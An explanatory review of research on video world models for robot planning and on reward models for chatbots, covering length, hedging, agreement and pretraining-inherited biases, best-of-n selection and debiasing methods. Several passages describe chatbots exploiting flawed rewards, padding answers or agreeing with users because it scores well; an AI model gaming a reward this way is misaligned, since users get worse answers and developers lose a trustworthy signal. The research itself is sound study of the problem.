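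### Videos that look right

Developers of video generators often judge them by how good the videos look. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead used the generators to help agents act. An agent proposes several plans, the generator makes a video of what would follow from each, and the agent carries out the most promising one before planning again.

In one task the agent had to identify an object that was partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. It succeeded in 50.3% of 551 trials without a generator, 58.3% with Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) and 57.7% with SVD (1.5 billion). Further training the generators on recordings of actions and their results raised the last two figures to 62.6% and 61.0%, so the small model with this training beat the large one without it. Generators helped much less with a robot arm, perhaps because contact between objects is hard to predict.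 The best one raised success from 44.5% to 46.5% for an agent based on a vision-language model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that visual quality was a poor guide to success, and they conclude that controllability matters more. They measure controllability by how closely the generated view matches what the camera shows after the action, which is a form of predictive accuracy. Their visual quality scores come from programs that imitate human taste and are not given the true outcome. The result therefore supports judging a model by how well it predicts the effects of actions rather than by how good its output looks. Lambert and colleagues, however, found that their altered model did worse at control even though its likelihood was just as high.

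*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 video models on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and combined 16 measures of video quality into one score. The score's correlation with human ratings was 0.83, but only 0.60 with the videos' usefulness for training robots and 0.36 with success when the models planned the robot's movements. The last two figures are uncertain because each comes from only six models, and with six points even unrelated quantities often show a correlation of 0.6.

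Wan 2.6 and Veo 3.1, two commercial generators, were among the best for image quality, at 0.68 and 0.66, but they scored only 0.12 for the accuracy of the arm's path. CtrlWorld scored lower for image quality, at 0.35, but higher for path accuracy, at 0.48. The comparison is partly unequal because CtrlWorld receives the robot's actions, while the commercial models work from a text instruction. Shang and colleagues also used CtrlWorld to estimate how often different robot policies would succeed. Its estimates correlated strongly with results in the simulator but were consistently too high.

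Planning scores can also be low for reasons unrelated to the world model. WorldArena uses a second network to work out the robot's movements from the generated video, and *KineBench* (2026) warns that such networks often fail in unfamiliar situations. Scores also depend on how many possible futures the agent simulates. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues raised that number from 3 to 11 per trial, success with SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0%, with no change to the model.

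### Data, compounding errors and chance

Some of the newest models predict their own next latent state without reconstructing the image. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested one of these models on three tasks. To measure its errors in physical units, they trained a decoder to read object positions from the latent states of real images, then applied it to the predicted states. They trained the model for five more epochs (passes through the data) and measured how well a planner performed with it.

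In a task where the agent has to reach a goal through a doorway, the extra training cut prediction error by 93%, but the planner's success rate changed by −0.7 percentage points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). The original model had succeeded 82% to 88% of the time, so there was room for improvement.

In a block-pushing task, the first epoch cut the error by 32% and raised success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the remaining error by 11%, but success hardly changed. Cheung and He conclude that the benefit of better predictions runs out after one epoch, but it may have continued undetected. If reducing the error had kept helping as much as it did in the first epoch, the later epochs would have added only about 1.1 percentage points, which is too little to detect reliably in 450 trials. The doorway result is stronger evidence.

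Data coverage mattered in the block task. Before the extra training, the planner succeeded 80% of the time when the block started in places that were rare in the data, and 100% when it started in common ones. Cheung and He tried to close this gap by training the model on more examples from the rare places. Success there rose by 1.2 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +6.0, so the added examples may have done nothing or helped a good deal.

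They also nearly reported a false improvement. A new loss based on physical positions seemed to cut prediction error in the doorway task by more than 90%, but the same amount of extra training without that loss cut it just as much. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language agents. Training them to predict their surroundings improved their performance, but training them on mismatched observations also produced a substantial gain, which better predictions cannot explain.

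A test of single predictions also misses how errors grow. Suppose a model adds a new error $\varepsilon$ at each step and multiplies its existing error $e_k$ by a factor $g$:

$$e_{k+1} = g\,e_k + \varepsilon$$

A model with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $g = 0.9$ has an error of about 9 after 25 steps. A model with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $g = 1.1$ has an error of about 49. The second model has half the one-step error, but about five times the error for a planner that looks 25 steps ahead. This is a failure of prediction, and a developer could discover it without knowing the goal by testing the model on longer sequences.

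Testing predictions over more steps does not always help. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained a Dreamer-type model on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In five of eight training runs, the planner's score eventually collapsed while the model's predictions on held-out data kept improving. In ten of twelve later runs, errors in predicting total reward over many steps also kept falling.

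Smolyanskiy and Shock tried 108 statistics that a developer could compute without playing the game, and none reliably predicted a collapse. The most promising one failed on new runs. They also withdrew their earlier claim to have found a reliable predictor, which had rested on a single run. One configuration collapsed on one kind of graphics card but not on another, even with the same random seed. All 108 statistics start from situations in the recorded data, but the planner's actions can lead to other situations.

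The model also underestimated the penalty for a crash, the most important event in the game. A crash loses 100 points. The model predicted a loss of about 80 when the crash was in its observations, but only 7 to 10 when it had to predict the crash 25 steps ahead. This underestimate appeared in every run Smolyanskiy and Shock checked, including those that never collapsed, so it cannot explain the collapses by itself.

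### Where prediction was enough

Plain prediction did well when the agent caused most of what changed in the image. On clean backgrounds, Li's three methods ended with similar scores, and STARWM only matched DreamerV3. In a set of robot-arm tasks with clean backgrounds, LAPO reached 85% of the expert's success rate, compared with 83% for the version that used the agent's outline. To redraw the image, these models already had to represent what the reward depended on.

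It may also help if the reward is easy to read from the observations. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained the same kind of model on Reacher, and none of the eight runs collapsed. In Reacher, the current observation and action determine the reward almost completely. In LunarLander, they account for only 29% of the reward's variation, partly because the game doesn't show the internal signals that determine whether the craft has crashed or come to rest. With only two tasks to compare, this explanation is plausible but not established.

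Even in LunarLander, a model trained on prediction could be useful. An agent that practised entirely inside one of the models averaged 189.5 points in the real game, while an agent that learned in the game itself averaged 183.7 and needed about 65 times as many real steps. But Smolyanskiy and Shock had to play the game with many saved versions of the model to find one good enough.

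## What happens when rewards follow surface features?

In the world-model experiments, each task came with its own reward. Chatbots have no ready-made reward, so developers train them to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. If length or formatting raises the score, those features become part of the chatbot's objective.

### Learning from pairs

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned to predict text. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the standard design. Developers keep the language model's network, which turns a question and an answer into a list of numbers. They add a small "reward head", typically a single linear layer, that turns the list into a score. Each training example is a question $q$ with one answer that a judge preferred, $y^+$, and one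 that the judge rejected, $y^-$. Training lowers the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(q,y^+) - r(q,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ again converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. A lead of 2 gives 0.13 if the preferred answer is ahead and 2.13 if the rejected one is.

The loss depends only on the difference in scores, so any feature that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones can lower it. If the better answer were also the longer one in every pair, a model that measured length would fit the data as well as one that measured quality. Real datasets are less extreme, and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that judges choose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs.

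If judges cared only about quality, a reward model that recognised quality perfectly would not need to consider length. But a model that cannot tell which of two proofs is correct does slightly better by choosing the longer one. If that choice is right 60% of the time, using length alone lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.673, and counting words is much easier than checking a proof. This is a sensible way to predict what judges will prefer until a chatbot starts writing long answers because they score well, since length then carries less information about quality. According to Wang and colleagues, trained reward models also amplify the mild imbalance in the data into a strong correlation between length and reward.

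### Leanings from pretraining

The language model that a reward model is built on can also shape its scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up a result from the team's earlier work, in which reward models scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

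They found this by exhaustive token search. A token is a word or part of a word, and there are few enough that a computer can score every possible one-token answer. In the new study, they tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They then compared how the models ranked words from a psychologists' dictionary of two broad kinds of value, agency (such as success and skill) and communion (such as love and friendship).

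For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words on average (3.7 against 2.3), while those of Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words.

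The language models themselves showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words, even before their developers had trained them to follow instructions. To compare whole vocabularies, Christian and colleagues used a formula from the usual method of training chatbots. Developers reward a chatbot for high scores but penalise it for drifting from its starting behaviour, $\pi_0$. The best policy under this arrangement is

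$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ plus a constant. Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn the first into the second.

Christian and colleagues calculated this reward for turning a Gemma model into a Llama model. They weighted each token by its average probability under the two models, because otherwise tokens that neither model would ever use could dominate the ranking. Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families.

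They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings, and repeated the token search after every thousand steps. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. More data helped, but not in every case:

| Language models compared | Preference pairs | Gap between reward models after training |
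|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Smaller, but still present |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 100,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, with a regulariser | Over 630,000 | Still large |

Another group trained the models in the last row, using a method designed to preserve the network's ability to generate text. The method may also preserve the network's leanings, so the row doesn't show that ordinary training would need more than 630,000 pairs. The Qwen result is harder to dismiss. Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and its gap seemed, if anything, to widen in the run with 77,000 pairs.

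The question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. Preference data probably contain few relevant comparisons, so the scores would follow associations the network already had, as expected of a prior when there is little evidence. The narrowing gap between Llama and Gemma is consistent with evidence correcting the prior, but developers can check only the leanings they think to test. A developer who trains a Llama chatbot with a Llama-based reward model may also get the same leaning from both the chatbot's starting behaviour and its reward.

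Single words are a narrow test. In the earlier work, searches for longer answers found similar patterns, but nobody has measured how much these leanings change a full-length reply. The controlled runs also used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters. Larger models may have the same problem, since the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with size in the comparison of language models.

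### Styles, hedges and agreement

Fein and colleagues, whose five reward models all failed a test for length bias, also tested whether rewards follow the writing styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated the probability it assigned to an answer, then subtracted the median for the other nine. A high difference means the answer resembles that model's writing more than the others'. Across 4,800 answers, the correlation between this difference and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

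Squaring those figures suggests that resemblance to one model's style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. This may overstate the bias, because some language models may be better than others at recognising good answers. Subtracting the median removes only what all the models agree on, so a better model's measure would still correlate with reward even if the reward model ignored style.

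Other tests give clearer evidence of error because their questions have known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five scored a direct wrong answer above a hesitant wrong one. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored it above the correct one 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly without the suggestion.

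Fein and colleagues could remove some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the network's internal state $h$ over hesitant answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, as a direction $p$. They then replaced $h$ with

$$h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

so that the reward head could no longer read anything along that direction. This reduced the biases for length and hedging, and for some models the bias towards answers in certain positions. It did not work for agreement with the user, where removing the direction also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

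### Easy and hard cases

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce style bias by changing how much each training pair counted. They measured the results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents answers in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. A case is easy when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the wrong answer does, so a reward model that follows style does well on easy cases and badly on hard ones.

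To weight the training pairs, Wang and colleagues sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained model with 9 billion parameters. If copies with a lower loss on a pair also tend to have a lower loss on hard cases, giving that pair more weight should help with hard cases. They used the covariances between these losses to choose weights that would raise the loss on easy cases and lower it on hard ones, then retrained the model. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

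| Training data | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mean of five runs | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Reweighted, mean of five runs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Original, single run | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Reweighted, single run | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 |
| Reweighted by length alone, single run | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 |

The original model did worse than chance on hard cases. Retraining was meant to lower accuracy on easy cases, because much of the model's accuracy there came from style. Accuracy on normal cases, the best guide to whether the model can recognise a correct answer, fell slightly. The retrained model therefore relied less on style but was no better at judging quality. A model with the same ability and no style bias would score about 70% in all three columns.

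The last row shows a cruder correction that overshot. Its weights depended only on the difference in length between the two answers, and the resulting model preferred short answers so strongly that it did better on hard cases than on easy ones.

Even the more careful weights lowered accuracy on some questions. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is a full answer, which is longer than a refusal. On easy cases of this kind, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the judge had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. When they restored the normal weight of these pairs, accuracy fell by only 13.3 points, and the gain on hard cases remained. Length is partly a sign of quality, so a correction that treats it as pure error also removes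 some useful information.

The improvement on RM-Bench is less surprising because Wang and colleagues used that benchmark both to define the target and to measure the result. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points, even though they had also consulted it when choosing their settings.

A much larger set of carefully selected preferences seems to work better. Wang and colleagues quote results for a Skywork model trained on 26 million pairs. It scored 97.0% on easy cases, 95.0% on normal ones and 86.5% on hard ones, so better data improved its judgement of quality as well as reducing its style bias. But it is also one of the five models that failed Fein and colleagues' length test.

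### Choosing the highest score

A benchmark shows how a reward model scores answers that somebody else has chosen. In use, its scores determine which answers the chatbot gives, and a high score is partly a sign of a favourable error. Suppose the score is $s = q + e$, where quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\; s$$

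If both variances are 1, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the error variance is 4, its expected quality is 0.6.

Searching over more answers still improves the quality of the one chosen, although the score exaggerates that quality by a growing amount. With both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected quality of about 1.77, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 2.29. A perfect scorer would find answers with expected qualities of about 2.51 and 3.24.

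This changes if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. When quality is normal with variance 1 and the error is independent, the expected quality at any score has an exact formula. Let $m(s)$ be the probability density of scores, $\varphi$ the density of quality and $f$ the density of error. Then $m(s) = \int \varphi(s-e)\,f(e)\,de$. Differentiating $\varphi(s-e)$ multiplies it by $-(s-e)$, which is $-q$, so

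$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = -\frac{d}{ds}\ln m(s)$$

Expected quality therefore depends on how quickly higher scores become rare. With normal errors, they become rare faster and faster, so a higher score always indicates better quality. If the error's density eventually falls exponentially, like $e^{-s}$, expected quality levels off at 1 and further searching doesn't raise it.

When the error has a heavier tail, searching through too many answers makes the result worse. Suppose the error follows a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so its density falls roughly as the inverse fourth power of its size. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected quality of about 1. At a score of 10, roughly the top score among a thousand answers, expected quality is about 0.4. At 100, roughly the top score among a million, it is 0.04. Only a large error could have produced a score that high, so the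 developer ends up with an answer of almost average quality.

Tests with few samples can miss rare errors. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, note that rare surface features typically appear only when a developer chooses among many answers. If one answer in a thousand triggers a serious scoring error, a set of 64 answers will include such an answer about 6% of the time. When Fein and colleagues tested their correction for length on sets of 64, the average accuracy of the chosen answers to mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. This result is encouraging for ordinary length bias but is weak evidence about rare errors.

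Independent errors, however large, at worst bring the chosen answers back to average quality. A systematic distortion, in which the error depends on a feature the chatbot controls, can push quality below average. Suppose every 100 extra words add 0.5 to the error and, by wasting the reader's time, lower quality by 0.2. The score rises by 0.3, so a chatbot trained on it will add more words. After 1,000 extra words, the score is 3 higher and quality is 2 lower. Averaging several reward models does not help if they all give the same bonus for length. A penalty for drifting from the starting behaviour limits the padding, but weakening that penalty to get better answers also lets the padding grow.

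### When one feature replaces another

The obvious fix is to subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this in training a Llama chatbot with 3 billion parameters, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and training four chatbots at each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

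Training without the length penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. Confidence may have risen because hedging adds words and reward models already score hedged answers lower. The experiment does not show that the extra confidence caused the errors, since shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning.

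The formula for the best policy helps to explain why removing one feature can increase another. Suppose the reward is the sum of length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations from its average in the chatbot's original answers, where they are jointly normal. With $\beta = 1$, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward. The table shows what happens if the developer then removes length from the reward:

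| Correlation in original answers | Shift in length, before and after removal | Shift in confidence, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5, then −0.5 | +0.5, then +1 |
| 0 | +1, then 0 | +1, then +1 |
| +0.5 | +1.5, then +0.5 | +1.5, then +1 |

The change to the reward is the same in every row. If confident answers tend to be short, removing the reward for length doubles the shift towards confidence, because that reward had favoured less confident answers. If confident answers tend to be long, removing it reduces the shifts towards both length and confidence.

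*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or removes useful information. This holds even if researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof keeps the set and the reward model the same and produces all three outcomes by varying only the chatbot's starting behaviour. Researchers can tell the outcomes apart by examining the answers a chatbot gives after training on the corrected reward, as long as they measure quality and the other surface features as well as the one they corrected. None of the 30 published correction methods the paper surveys came with all this evidence.

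One published method estimates how reward changes with answer length across all questions, then subtracts that trend. For five reward models, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled questions. But the pooled result can mislead, because a chatbot chooses among answers to the same question. Within questions, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before.

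### Separating quality from its correlates

A developer may not know which surface features to correct, so Srivastava and colleagues use a method that doesn't require a list. They take two answers from the training data, pair them with an unrelated question, and label them a tie because neither answers it. The loss for a tie is lowest when the scores are equal, so training discourages the reward model from rewarding length or formatting alone. They also have a language model improve or worsen an answer in one respect, such as accuracy, and train on the original paired with the altered version. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by up to 5.4%. The method still depends on the language model to identify what makes an answer good.

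In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) ask when data can identify quality. They assume that hidden variables generate each text, and that the text preserves all the information in them. Their first theorem also assumes that the developer can measure a surrogate for the surface feature, such as length. Some hidden variables depend on the surrogate, and the rest are independent of it. The theorem requires the probability of any event involving the surrogate-dependent variables to change with the surrogate.

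Under these assumptions, a model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and surrogate values can recover the independent variables, up to a recoding that loses no information. The recovered variables must have the same distribution whatever the surrogate's value. They therefore contain no information about the surface feature, because if they did, their distribution would change with the surrogate. A reward model trained only on these variables cannot follow the surface feature.

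The drawback of this guarantee is that, under the theorem, everything that depends on the surrogate counts as spurious. Complete answers tend to be longer than incomplete ones, so a reward model that ignored everything related to length would also ignore some of what makes an answer complete. The questions about video games show how much this loss can matter.

Ng and colleagues tested their method with small, older language models. They inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right" mostly into preferred answers in the training data, then varied how well it predicted correctness in the tests. The method's lowest test accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. The method greatly reduced reliance on agreement but did not produce a good judge of correctness.

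Ng and colleagues' second theorem needs no surrogate. It assumes several labellers, each giving rewards that are a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. If one labeller responds to variables 1 to 4 and another to variables 3 to 5, they share variables 3 and 4. The theorem shows that one can identify the shared variables as a group from data if the texts and the labellers' weights both vary enough and the distribution of each labeller's rewards determines its parameters. Ng and colleagues did not test this version on real labellers.

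The shared variables are exactly those that make up quality only if every labeller responds to every aspect of quality and no surface feature influences all labellers. The second condition is doubtful for length, since judges choose the longer answer more often than not, although this doesn't show that every judge prefers longer answers. If they all do, their judgements cannot separate length from quality, just as a reporter that predicts human judgement can fit its training data as well as an honest one. Hiring more labellers would help only if some of them were indifferent to length.
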